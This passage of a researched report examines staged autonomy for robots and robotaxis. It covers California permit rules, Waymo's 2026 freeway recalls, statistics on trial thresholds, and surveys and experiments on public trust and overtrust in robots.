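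The company therefore has to make most of its argument in the safety case. The rules require it to show that the driving system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury, and to cover cybersecurity and the safety of the AI, among other subjects. For driverless cars, the company also has to describe how quickly remote staff respond, the average and maximum delay on the connection, and how it tests its emergency plans. The DMV can consult outside experts. But as Covington points out, the rules don't define "unreasonable risk". A company therefore can't know in advance what result would be good enough, and the public can't check whether the DMV has applied the same standard to every company.

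After deployment, a company needs approval for seven kinds of change, including a new area, a new type of road, a different vehicle model, longer hours, and an increase in top speed of more than 15 miles an hour. For a car, each application requires 25,000 more test miles and an updated safety case. The list doesn't include a new software release or a larger fleet. A company may mention its expected fleet size in the safety case, but the list doesn't require new approval for doubling the fleet, even though twice as many cars can send twice as many requests in a blackout.

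### Moving a company back down

The new rules also let the DMV withdraw part of a company's permission. It can reduce the fleet in one area, shorten the operating hours, prohibit driving in bad weather or require a test driver in the car again. Normally it must give 30 days' notice, but if it finds an imminent hazard it can restrict or suspend the permit immediately, and the company's request for a hearing doesn't delay the order. To regain what it lost, the company has to show how it fixed the problem. These partial measures make it easier for the DMV to act early, because it doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and stopping the whole service, which it did to the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023.

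Some of the rules address problems like those in San Francisco's blackout, when Waymo kept emergency dispatchers on hold. From July 1, 2026, companies must certify that they answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also declare an area off limits, which gives the company two minutes to order its cars to leave or avoid it. The deadline applies only to issuing the order, so a car with a flat battery could remain in the area. The DMV's announcement also lists access to manual overrides as a requirement, but the deployment rules set conditions for an override only "if" the vehicle has one.

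In Britain, local authorities have more say. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can permit a passenger service in named areas and vehicles for up to five years. If the service resembles a taxi, the local taxi licensing authority must consent. In London, where Waymo plans to operate, that authority is Transport for London. In California, the company only has to notify local authorities in writing, so San Francisco has no equivalent veto. The British time limit also shifts the burden of proof to the company, which has to make its case again when the permit runs out. A California deployment permit has no expiry date, so the DMV has to find a reason to intervene.

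### Progressive autonomy in a laboratory

A permit for city streets has to describe the operating domain in words such as "heavy rain". In a chemistry laboratory, engineers can often use numbers. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, in which AI plans an experiment, robots carry it out, and the AI uses the result to plan the next one. The framework represents the state of the laboratory as a list of measurements, *x*, and each limit as an inequality:

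cᵢ(x) ≤ 0

If a reactor's temperature must not exceed 80°C, one of these limits is T − 80 ≤ 0, where T is the temperature in °C. The permitted domain is the set of states that satisfy every limit.

A second rule restricts how fast the laboratory can approach a limit. In its simplest form, for the reactor, it is:

temperature rise per minute ≤ γ × (80 − T)

If engineers set γ to 0.1, the reactor may heat up by at most 2 degrees a minute at 60°C, but only 0.2 at 78°C. If the AI's command would exceed that limit, the software makes the smallest correction that satisfies the rule. The guarantee holds only if the equipment can control the temperature. If the reaction produces heat faster than the cooler can remove it, the temperature will pass 80°C whatever the software commands.

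Each operation goes through six phases. The AI creates a request. The system then reads the current state and reserves the equipment, simulates the operation, checks the result against the limits, carries out the operation, and confirms the outcome. If any phase fails, the system aborts the operation, rolls it back and logs the failure. The idea comes from databases, which can undo a half-finished transaction. A laboratory can return a robot arm to its starting position but can't unmix two chemicals, so the checks before execution matter far more than the rollback.

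*Safe-SDL* treats progressive autonomy and human oversight as essential to responsible deployment. In a laboratory, a chemist might approve every experiment at first, then only those close to a limit or involving an unfamiliar type of reaction, and eventually only review the logs. Raising a temperature limit from 80 to 100°C would be a separate step.

Autonomy should be easier to extend in stages in a robotic chemistry laboratory than on a road, because the log records attempts as well as failures and people can be kept out of the room. But such a laboratory is meant to try things nobody has tried, and a thousand safe runs of familiar reactions are little evidence about a new one. It would make more sense to extend the system's autonomy for one family of reactions at a time than for chemistry in general.

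### Levels of earned autonomy

Eide and Holt propose similarly narrow permissions for robots, each tied to one machine, one class of task and one site. They call the scheme "levels of earned autonomy". Their company, Wybe Labs, published the unreviewed proposal in September 2026 and is accepting comments until November 30. No standards body has adopted it.

The levels run from A0, teleoperation, to A5, full autonomy without supervision or a restricted domain. Eide and Holt think the available evidence couldn't support A5, so no robot can currently earn it. A robot that physically assists people can't go above A2, which requires live supervision, and one used for clinical actions can't go above A1. A robot that keeps learning on site can't go above A3, since after a month it may no longer behave like the robot that passed the test. Evidence from a factory doesn't count in a care home, nor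 does evidence from a care home count in a private household.

These ceilings would probably exclude the insulin robot that works under a doctor's rules. In Eide and Holt's version of that scene, a resident asks for insulin, and the robot refuses, calls a nurse and records the request. This protects the resident from a second dose if a nurse forgot to record the first. It also means the robot could never be allowed to bring insulin unsupervised, however well it had handled insulin before.

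Eide and Holt work through the example of a robot that delivers meals in a care home. It starts with a provisional permission at A2. To reach A3, at which it works without constant supervision, it has to meet four conditions:

- at least 400 supervised hours on that task at that site;
- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours that are attributable to the robot's behaviour;
- correct use of the fallback sequence at least 98 percent of the time;
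- no unresolved incident involving a near miss, an injury or anything worse.

Demotion is automatic. A near miss or minor injury suspends the permission, and an injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it. A robot whose record later falls below the required standard drops one level. California's rules, by contrast, let the DMV decide whether to act. Automatic demotion leaves less room for exceptions, but it could discourage reporting. A care worker who knows that reporting a near miss will leave her carrying forty trays herself may decide that a borderline incident doesn't count.

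### Do 400 hours prove enough?

Eide and Holt acknowledge that data from real deployments didn't determine their thresholds. Even so, anyone can calculate how well the thresholds would separate good robots from bad ones. At 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, a robot can have one intervention in 400 hours and still pass. If interventions happen independently at a constant rate, and a robot would average *m* of them in the trial, its chance of having no more than one is:

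P(0 or 1) = e^(−m) × (1 + m)

A robot exactly at the limit has *m* = 1 and fails about 26 percent of the time. One that is four times worse has *m* = 4 and passes about 9 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot is within the limit, the care home would need about 1,200 hours without any intervention, by the rule of three. The two tests make very different mistakes:

| True interventions per 100 hours | Chance of passing 400 hours with at most one | Chance of passing 1,200 hours with none |
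|---|---|---|
| 0.025 (a tenth of the limit) | 99.5% | 74% |
| 0.125 (half the limit) | 91% | 22% |
| 0.25 (the limit) | 74% | 5% |
| 0.5 (twice the limit) | 41% | 0.2% |
| 1.0 (four times the limit) | 9% | Less than 0.01% |

Many robots that need intervention at twice the permitted rate would pass the 400-hour test, while most that need it at half the permitted rate would fail the 1,200-hour test. A longer trial that allowed up to three interventions in about 3,100 hours would give the same 95 percent confidence as the 1,200-hour test, and a robot at half the permitted rate would pass 46 percent of the time instead of 22 percent. But at eight hours a day, that trial would last more than a year.

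The right test depends on what the interventions prevent. If staff mostly free a meal trolley from a doorway, 400 hours may be enough, since promoting a poor robot would waste some of their time. If they mostly stop the robot from hitting residents, a 9 percent chance of promoting a robot four times worse than the limit is far too high.

Repeated attempts also weaken the test. A robot four times worse than the limit has about a 38 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The home should therefore require a documented repair before each new attempt and keep failed attempts on the record.

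The fallback condition has a similar weakness. If the robot needs its fallback fewer than 50 times during the trial, a single mistake puts its success rate below 98 percent. Yet 49 correct responses out of 49 can't rule out a true failure rate of 6 percent, and showing 98 percent with 95 percent confidence would take 149 correct responses in a row. Because the fallback sequence ends with the robot waiting for a person, using it 49 times in 400 hours could mean that people have to help 49 times. The robot would then pass only if the home blamed it for no more than one of those. Somebody other than the manufacturer should decide which ones were the robot's fault, since some, such as a blocked corridor, may not be.

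Monitoring after promotion can correct some of these mistakes. If the home applied the same limit to the next 400 hours, it would catch a robot four times worse than the limit about 91 percent of the time, provided that people still noticed the errors. But at A3 nobody watches continuously, so some errors that a supervisor would have logged go uncounted, and the recorded rate might fall even if the robot got worse. To check for this, the home could have somebody follow the robot on randomly chosen days and compare the error rate on those days with the rate recorded on other days.

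### How Waymo lost the freeway twice

All these calculations assume that failures happen independently, which was clearly false for Waymo's cars in the spring of 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes 13 entries into freeway construction zones. One happened on April 11, five on April 19 and seven on May 18. Cars with the same software were making the same mistake at the same kind of roadworks. For a fleet, counting days with failures may therefore be more informative than counting each car's failure separately.

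The first six cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and entered pre-planned construction zones. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing these events on April 20. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its operations handled closures, then let the cars return. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had found and fixed the causes.

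On June 8, Waymo decided to recall all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo owned all the cars and could update their software remotely. It began the update on June 16, started returning cars to freeways on June 25, and had updated every affected car by June 29. The new software is better at recognising construction zones and slows the car down when it may be in one. Waymo also enabled remote assistants to give more help to cars that enter these zones.

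The withdrawal was proportionate in that cars lost their freeway permission for 37 days but kept working on city streets, where the fault did not apply. The first return to the freeway was less successful. Waymo's early measures dealt with closures like those in Phoenix, but within a month its cars had entered a construction zone by another route. Before restoring a permission, a company should test for the wider kind of failure, in this case any route into a closed lane, and not only the version it has already seen.

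This was also Waymo's second recall in just over a month, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). The earlier recall was issued because a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane it couldn't cross, but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo had no permanent repair ready, so it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. Every affected car had these changes by April 20, according to NHTSA. Narrowing the operating domain protects people while engineers work on the software, as long as the company can tell when the weather has crossed the limit.

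Waymo told Quartz (2026) that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily. This was faster than waiting for a regulator, since the second restriction came a day after the cars drove into the roadworks. The company also chose when to restrict its cars and when to lift the restrictions. California's new rules let a regulator step in, because the DMV can immediately suspend cars whose driving software is under an open federal recall. It doesn't have to do so, and for a fault limited to freeways, restricting the cars to other roads would usually be enough.

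### Fleet size and national rules

By late July, San Francisco's officials were asking for federal help. Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed national standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, driving through active crime scenes or backing up traffic at junctions (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). The city's mayor and its transport and public safety officials support the bill (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). The mayor had welcomed Waymo onto Market Street, which is closed to private cars, so his support for the bill suggests that the disruption reduced political goodwill towards the company.

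A permit tied to fleet size would limit how many cars a company can run and require evidence before it adds more. Standards for how a car behaves around a fire engine don't set that limit. Waymo had 3,000 cars in February 2026, and its June recall alone covered 3,871. A good argument for the permit is that during such growth a company can run short of remote staff, tow trucks and people to answer the emergency line, even while its crash rate per mile stays excellent.

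However, a fixed cap could do more harm than good. At the mileage Waymo reported in February, 1,000 of its cars drive about 70 million miles a year. At its published crash rates, they would have about 47 injury crashes over that distance, compared with 262 for human drivers. Keeping those cars off the road for a year would lead to roughly 215 more injury crashes if people drove all the same miles. The true number would be lower because robotaxis drive many miles empty between passengers, but the harm from the extra crashes would probably still outweigh a good deal of gridlock.

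It would be better to let a company expand as long as it passes a test at each stage. Before adding 500 more cars in a city, it might have to show in an unannounced exercise that it can answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, clear a closed area, and retrieve stranded cars within a set time. A company that prepared well could expand as fast as it liked.

Companies that operate in many states have reason to want uniform national rules, and the history of driverless trucks supports their case. According to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), these trucks advanced significantly in Texas while California effectively barred them. A truck that crosses several states can't easily change its software or remote staff at each border. Differing rules also make companies repeat tests that add little information.

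But uniform rules can also add duties, as Mullin's nationwide standards would. Strict rules also have some industry support. The truck developer Kodiak welcomed California's for providing regulatory clarity while maintaining oversight, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The DMV had already made one concession before finishing the rules. According to Sidley, it dropped its proposal that remote assistants, like remote drivers, hold a special permit, and required them to have only an ordinary driving licence.

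The case for lighter rules is strongest for requirements that provide little evidence. Waymo's fleet drives 25,000 miles in about an hour, so repeating that distance for each permit change can't reveal much about rare crashes, although driving in the new area may expose local problems such as an unusual junction. A regulator could require fewer miles from companies with long records if they published their intervention rates and reported each major software release. National rules could cover the vehicle, the data and the format of the safety case. Cities would still need a say in emergency exercises and closed areas, because a company's record in Phoenix can't show whether a tow truck will reach a stranded car in San Francisco during a blackout.

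## Do limited trials make people trust robots?

People's trust in a robot seems to depend on how well they see it perform, so a trial that goes badly can lower it. There is weaker evidence for the claim, often made by companies that sell robots, that people will accept the machines once they have met them. People who have ridden in a robotaxi are far more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't, but they chose to ride, and many may have liked the idea beforehand.

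### Trust, comfort, willingness and use

Surveys measure at least four things. Stated trust is how far people say they would rely on the machine. Comfort is how they expect to feel riding in it or working near it. Willingness is whether they say they would use it, and actual use is whether they have used it.

In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 British adults about driverless taxis. It found that 79 percent had little or no trust in them, while 59 percent said they wouldn't feel comfortable riding in one under any circumstances. At least 20 percent therefore gave answers that seem to conflict, because they distrusted the taxis but didn't rule out feeling comfortable in one. If price and convenience were the same, 85 percent would choose a taxi with a human driver.

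Americans answered similarly when YouGov asked them that August. Of those polled, 74 percent had little or no trust, 53 percent would not feel comfortable under any circumstances, and 78 percent would choose a human driver. Another 29 percent would feel comfortable only in good weather, so passengers care about the operating domain too.

People can also be willing to use a robot they fear. Sostav's *60% россиян боятся беспилотных такси* reports a Russian poll of 1,800 people in which 60 percent were afraid of driverless taxis because AI might escape human control, but 46 percent would agree to ride in one. At least 6 percent must therefore have been both afraid and willing to ride.

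Far fewer people have ridden in a driverless car than are willing to. In February, 5% of American adults said they had, according to a representative survey of 5,119 people in Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). By October, a Cox Automotive survey found that about one in five had, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). Robotaxi services grew in those eight months, but probably not enough to quadruple the share of people who had ridden. More likely, the surveys differed in whom they reached or how they worded the question.

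### Opinion in late 2026

Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities in a recent poll, with 73 percent uneasy about driverless cars, according to YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*. The percentages below show how people would feel about riding in a driverless car and come from the full table in Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*.

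| Country | Very or fairly comfortable | Very or fairly uncomfortable | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 43% | 44% | 12% |
| Poland | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| United States | 31% | 63% | 6% |
| Spain | 30% | 61% | 9% |
| Italy | 28% | 61% | 12% |
| France | 26% | 64% | 10% |
| Germany | 26% | 65% | 9% |
| Britain | 20% | 73% | 7% |

Auto Express says the 73 percent are uncomfortable with allowing the cars on British roads, but the table is about riding in them. Someone might never want to ride in a robotaxi and still not mind if others do.

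People can be uncomfortable with driverless cars now and still be optimistic about the technology. In Singapore, 62 percent think driverless cars will one day drive better than people. According to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, Londoners are mostly uncomfortable with the cars but tend to expect them to become as safe as human-driven ones.

By August 2016, the British government had approved trials of driverless cars in Greenwich, Bristol, Milton Keynes and Coventry. At that time, 53 percent of Britons said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, according to YouGov's *Driverless cars may be the transport of the future* (2016). The later figure of 73 percent measures discomfort rather than fear, so the difference doesn't prove that opinion has worsened. But most Britons are still not at ease with the idea ten years after those trials began.

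### Do people worry less where there are more robots?

The technology company Hexagon says limited trials do make people trust robots. It surveyed adults in nine countries, and its chief technology officer wrote up the results in TechRadar's *What the UK’s robot anxiety reveals about how automation will scale*, concluding that familiarity helps to reduce uncertainty. In Britain, 30 percent had seen or used a robot in real life and 52 percent felt worried about interacting with one. In South Korea, the figures were 50 percent and 29 percent.

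A comparison of countries can't show that exposure to robots makes people accept them. Companies may put more robots in places where people already welcome them, in which case acceptance leads to exposure. Or something else may cause both, such as a large electronics industry that employs many people and gets favourable press coverage.

National averages also don't show whether people who have met robots worry less. The British figures would be the same if all of the 30 percent who had met a robot were worried, and so would the South Korean figures if every worried person had met one. Hexagon would need to compare people who have and haven't met robots within each country, and would still have to rule out that enthusiasts seek robots out.

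The article is also selective. For China, where 75 percent have met a robot, it reports that 81 percent are excited about robots' potential but gives no figure for worry, and people can be both excited and worried. Hexagon sells automation technology, so it benefits if businesses conclude that using more robots will reduce worry.

*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026), a much larger study, used 2024 data from 29 countries on attitudes to driverless cars, robotic surgery and the loss of jobs to AI. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7 percent of the variation in people's answers, so differences in countries' exposure to robots could explain at most that share. Exposure could still matter more among individuals, because people in the same country differ in how many robots they have encountered. The study also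 found that South Koreans were consistently more comfortable than most with driverless cars and robotic surgery, so Hexagon may be right that they worry less, even if it is wrong about the reason.

The vice chairman of the Chinese carmaker XPeng makes a similar argument in Auto Express' *Only 13% of Europeans would get in a self-driving car, survey finds*, saying that Europe is "waiting for more exposure". The survey covered six European countries, and the article also says that 63 percent of Spaniards and 34 percent of Britons would travel in an autonomous car. If the six samples were the same size, those two countries alone would bring the average to 16 percent, more than the 13 percent in the headline, even if nobody in the other four agreed. The percentages therefore probably come from different questions, and it would be unwise to rely on any of them.

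### Riders chose to ride

Comparing riders with non-riders in one country avoids some of these problems. Pew Research Center found that 40 percent of Americans who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 percent of those who had not.

Riding might have caused the whole difference or none of it. Only 7 percent of adults were extremely or very comfortable. Pew's figures imply that about 29 percent of that group had ridden, compared with about 3 percent of everyone else. Successful first rides could produce this gap, but it would also appear if enthusiasts booked rides and nervous people stayed away.

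Asking riders whether they changed their minds is slightly more informative. In the Cox survey, 83 percent of riders said that riding had improved their view of autonomous vehicles, Marketplace reports. This suggests that most people who try a robotaxi like it. But they had to recall their earlier opinion, and people who have just enjoyed something may remember being more doubtful than they were. The riders had also volunteered, so we can't use the figure to predict how a frightened person would react.

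Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, reanalysed a 2021 survey of over 1,200 pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, where companies were testing automated cars. Car owners who were extremely familiar with the technology rated its safety 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among car owners who were not at all familiar with it. Again, people may have come to feel safer as they learned more, or people who already liked the technology may have read more about it.

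A before-and-after study would record people's opinions before the ride instead of relying on memory. It would also need a comparison group, since a crash in the news could change everyone's opinion between the two surveys. The best way to form that group is by lottery. Suppose a city recruits 2,000 residents who have never ridden in a robotaxi and offers a free ride to a randomly chosen half. Six months later, 40 percent of those offered a ride say they would be comfortable in a robotaxi, compared with 30 percent of the others. The offer has raised the share who say they would be comfortable by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.

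If only half of those offered a ride took it, the effect on riders would be about 20 points, assuming the offer itself changed nobody's mind. Comparing everyone who received an offer with everyone who didn't keeps the two groups alike, even though some of those offered a ride stayed at home. Comparing riders with non-riders would bring back the problem of volunteers. The study still wouldn't show how a ride affects someone who refuses even a free one. Asking again after six months matters because a pleasant first impression may fade.

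### Opinion as robotaxis spread

Repeated surveys can show whether opinion changes as robots become more common. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) found that 26 percent of Americans were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars in March 2025, and 25 percent were that September. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) put the figure at 32 percent in May 2026. With samples of this size, chance could produce a difference of about 5 points between two polls, so the latest rise of 7 points is probably real. Enthusiasm rose even though the San Francisco blackout happened between those two polls.

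By contrast, opinion of self-driving cars worsened in Australia, where the law does not yet allow fully driverless cars on public roads. In a repeated survey by the company Savvy, the share of people who distrusted self-driving cars or felt uncomfortable with them rose from 22.2 percent in 2023 to 34.4 percent in 2026, according to techAU's *Australian sentiment drops Autonomous Vehicles as we wait for AV legislation* (2026). The share who were mostly or fully comfortable fell from 29.3 to 17.5 percent.

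The surveys can't show whether Americans warmed to the cars because they could ride in them, or whether Australians soured on them because they only read about the crashes, though techAU blames sensational headlines for the Australian decline. The surveys asked different questions over different periods, and the two countries could differ for many other reasons. The American polls are also national, so they don't show whether enthusiasm rose more in cities with robotaxis.

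Rides alone could hardly have moved national opinion by 7 points. If 5 percent of adults had ridden, and riding had raised the share of riders who were very comfortable from 5 to 40 percent, the national figure would have risen by less than 2 points. A limited trial gives rides to even fewer people, so most of its effect on public opinion must come from what non-riders see on the street, hear from friends or read in the news.

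London offers a chance to study properly whether limited trials build trust. In June 2026, YouGov polled 1,053 Londoners for the Greater London Authority (GLA). GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) reports that 29 percent supported introducing autonomous passenger vehicles and 42 percent opposed it. Transport for London licensed robotaxi services two months later, so the poll could serve as the "before" measurement.

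If the GLA repeated the poll with the same questions and sample size, support would have to change by about 4 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. To separate the effect of London's robotaxis from that of national news, the GLA would also need matching polls in a city without robotaxis. The changes in the two cities would then have to differ by at least 5 or 6 points. Larger samples could detect a smaller effect. Asking people whether they had ridden in a robotaxi, only seen one or been held up by one would help explain any change.

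### What people see the robot do

Seeing a robot work badly may reduce trust. The Washington State nurses who stopped sending blood samples with the Moxi robot had seen more of it than survey respondents who had only heard of hospital robots. An experiment can test whether poor performance reduces trust by showing people both good and bad performance.

Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust*, recruited 70 people by university email and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a video about the risks of automated cars, another watched one about their safety benefits, and the third received no such information. At this point the information strongly affected trust. People who had heard about the risks trusted automated cars least, and those who had heard about the benefits trusted them most.

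Everyone then watched videos of two real robotaxi rides, in random order. On one ride, the car drove smoothly. On the other, it couldn't get through a construction zone, received incorrect guidance from its remote support team and did not clearly explain why it needed help. After each video, participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale:

| Information beforehand | Trust after the smooth ride | Trust after the ride with errors |
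|---|---|---|
| Risks | 5.12 | 3.22 |
| None | 5.18 | 3.39 |
| Safety benefits | 5.35 | 3.49 |

In every group, trust was 1.8 to 1.9 points lower after the ride with errors, and the earlier information no longer made a statistically significant difference. Confidence was the emotion most closely linked to the difference in trust between the rides. It statistically accounted for about 47 percent of that difference, compared with 18 percent for anxiety and 11 percent for hostility.

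The finding that information lost its effect is less certain than the finding about errors. After the ride with errors, the group told about benefits still rated its trust 0.27 points higher than the group told about risks. With about 23 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of a point in favor of the risks group to three-quarters of a point in favor of the benefits group. Between the first questionnaire and the later one, the question also changed from automated cars in general to the ride people had just watched. Someone might judge a ride by what happened on it and still remember the crash statistics when deciding whether to support robotaxis.

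The size of the effect of errors also calls for some caution. Part of the trust scale measures opinions of the car's performance, judgement and reactions, so a visible mistake lowers the score almost by definition. The participants were 25 years old on average, sat safely at a desk and gave their ratings immediately. The experiment can't show how long the loss of trust would last, or whether ten smooth rides would repair it.

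*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, a doctoral dissertation by Kaufman (2025), includes a study of a different kind of error. In simulated drives, the car gave explanations that could be wrong about what it was doing or why. Kaufman measured comfort, reliance on the car, satisfaction and confidence in its driving, and found that an error's effect depended on the driving context. He considered two aspects, how difficult the driving seemed and how much harm seemed possible.

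The two studies differ in ways that could easily lead to different results. A wrong explanation may annoy a passenger without suggesting that the car will crash, whereas a car that fails at a construction zone has driven badly. Avetisyan and colleagues' video combined bad driving with a poor explanation, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Psychologists distinguish three kinds of trust in automation: a person's general tendency to trust it, trust learned through experience with a particular system, and trust in a specific situation. One error could sharply reduce a passenger's trust during a ride while barely changing their view of driverless cars. Researchers running a robotaxi trial should therefore ask about both, and record whether the ride included an error and how dangerous the situation was. If the trial takes place only on quiet roads, the answers will be weak evidence of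 how people would react to the same error in heavy traffic.

### Does the promise of human oversight help?

Many people say they want a person in charge. In XPeng's survey, 61 percent named loss of human control as a leading fear about AI, according to Auto Express. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* reports that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Underground services, "especially if there was a staff member on board".

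The London poll suggests that a human presence raises acceptance, but not necessarily because passengers expect that person to control the train. Staff can also help a wheelchair user, deal with a threatening passenger or lead people out of a tunnel. A remote assistant watching through a camera can do little of this, so the result may not apply to robotaxis.

In a March 2026 survey of 1,540 people in Britain, a clear majority wanted government and regulators to act before robotaxi services scaled up, according to Highways News' *Britons ‘cautious but curious’ about driverless taxis*. Some of those who wanted rules might still refuse to ride once the rules existed.

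A simple experiment could measure how the promise of remote human help affects people's willingness to use a robotaxi. Researchers would describe the same service to two randomly chosen groups, and tell only one of them that remote staff help the car on request. They would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in willingness from 30 to 35 percent. They could tell a third group about the staff and how many cars each assistant serves. If willingness was higher in the group told only about the staff than in either of the others, that group had probably imagined closer supervision than it would get.

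A promise of human help has to match the real arrangement. Waymo could truthfully tell passengers that remote staff answer queries from the car, but not that somebody watches every journey. Human help can also disappoint passengers. In Avetisyan and colleagues' experiment, one of the errors was incorrect guidance from the remote team that was meant to reassure them.

### Worries that no ride can answer

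A passenger can't learn from a driverless ride, even a perfect one, what will happen to taxi drivers. Auto Express reports that in the eight-country poll, more than 60 percent of Britons expect driverless vehicles to have a negative effect on jobs. Across the 29 countries that Bautista and colleagues studied, roughly six in ten adults worry that AI will take over many jobs people now do.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego analyzed answers from 4,631 American adults surveyed by Pew. About 85 percent expected driverless cars to cause job losses, and 46 percent expected them to widen the income gap, according to KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles*. More than 62 percent said they probably or definitely would not want to ride in one. KPBS gives no date for the survey, so these answers may predate the widespread use of robotaxis.

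Respondents who knew more about automated vehicles, or who had more education or higher incomes, were more willing to ride in them but also more likely to expect job losses and greater inequality. If the same pattern held over time, offering free rides could increase both ridership and worry about jobs. That would make sense, because a car that drives well is a more believable replacement for a taxi driver than one that gets stuck.

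People also worry about security, and a safe ride doesn't show them whether an attacker could take over the fleet. In Hexagon's survey, 51 percent of people were concerned about someone hacking or misusing robots, 41 percent about job losses, and 41 percent about malfunction or harm.

Answering these worries takes more than a ride in the vehicle. Independent tests could help people judge security. On jobs, a spokesperson for the British union GMB has asked for a transition plan for taxi drivers and possibly a fund to support them, according to Auto Express. Trial organisers should ask about jobs and security separately from comfort. Otherwise, they may mistake passengers' enjoyment of the ride for public agreement to the service.

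## When is trust in a robot misplaced, and what does a trial owe the public?

One enjoyable robotaxi ride gives a passenger very little evidence of how often the car fails. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the robot is at the task. The usual reference is John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*. According to Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, in *Overtrusting robots*, Lee and See describe trust as an attitude in which a person expects somebody or something to help them reach a goal, although the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. People overtrust a robot when they trust it beyond what it can do, and they can also trust it too little. The nurses who refused to send blood samples with a robot that got lost were probably well calibrated.

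Wagner (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, treats trusting a robot as accepting a risk, which he calculates by multiplying the possible loss by its probability. People can therefore overtrust a robot by underestimating either the probability or the loss. A patient may think a delivery robot never bumps into anyone, or may know that it sometimes does but not realise that it weighs 300 pounds.

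### Why a short trial misleads people

Suppose a robot makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 trips, and 500 people each take 20 trips during a trial. Nobody's own experience will match the robot's true failure rate. About 490 people will see no mistakes, so the robot will look perfect to them. The other ten or so will typically see one mistake in 20 trips, a failure rate of 5 percent, fifty times the true rate.

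The few mistakes also sharply reduce trust. Participants in a study by Avetisyan and colleagues trusted a robotaxi far less after watching a ride with errors. If the ten people who experienced mistakes talk to a reporter, thousands who never took part will hear about the mistakes but not the 9,990 trips that went well. A trial can therefore leave most participants overconfident and much of the public too worried.

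Publishing the true failure rate would help both groups. Organisers could also measure calibration by asking people how many of the next 1,000 trips they expect to go wrong, then comparing their answers with the failures recorded in the robot's log. A survey about comfort would count somebody who expects no failures as satisfied, without showing that they overestimate the robot's reliability.

### Following a robot that has just got lost

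The best-known experiment on overtrust used a staged fire. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes how Paul Robinette and colleagues recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, without telling them the study's real purpose. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which a hidden researcher controlled, led them to a conference room. For some, it first entered the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down.

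While the volunteers were in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up in red. It pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

In the main comparison in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers also ran smaller exploratory tests of other failures. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. According to Georgia Tech, furniture blocked the room, and some people followed the robot's directions anyway.

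All 13 people who had seen the robot's mistakes followed it, but with a group this small, up to about 21 percent of similar people might still refuse. People can also follow a robot without trusting it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists the researchers' possible explanations: participants may have sensed that there was no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it. Politeness could lead someone the wrong way in a real fire too, though. The hallway was also smoky, so trying another exit wasn't obviously foolish.

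People may obey a robot even after they come to trust it less. Aroyo and colleagues describe another experiment, by Salem and colleagues, in which a robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests. Participants thought it less reliable and trustworthy but still did most of what it asked, even when this damaged property or leaked information. A questionnaire about trust would not have measured this compliance.

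### Later experiments on erring robots

The staged fire's result surprised the researchers because simulations had suggested the opposite. Robinette and Wagner (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, found that trust fell significantly after a single failure in a navigation task. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that a sense of danger may make people hand responsibility to the robot. That is plausible, but a real building also differs from a simulation in other ways, such as having an experimenter nearby.

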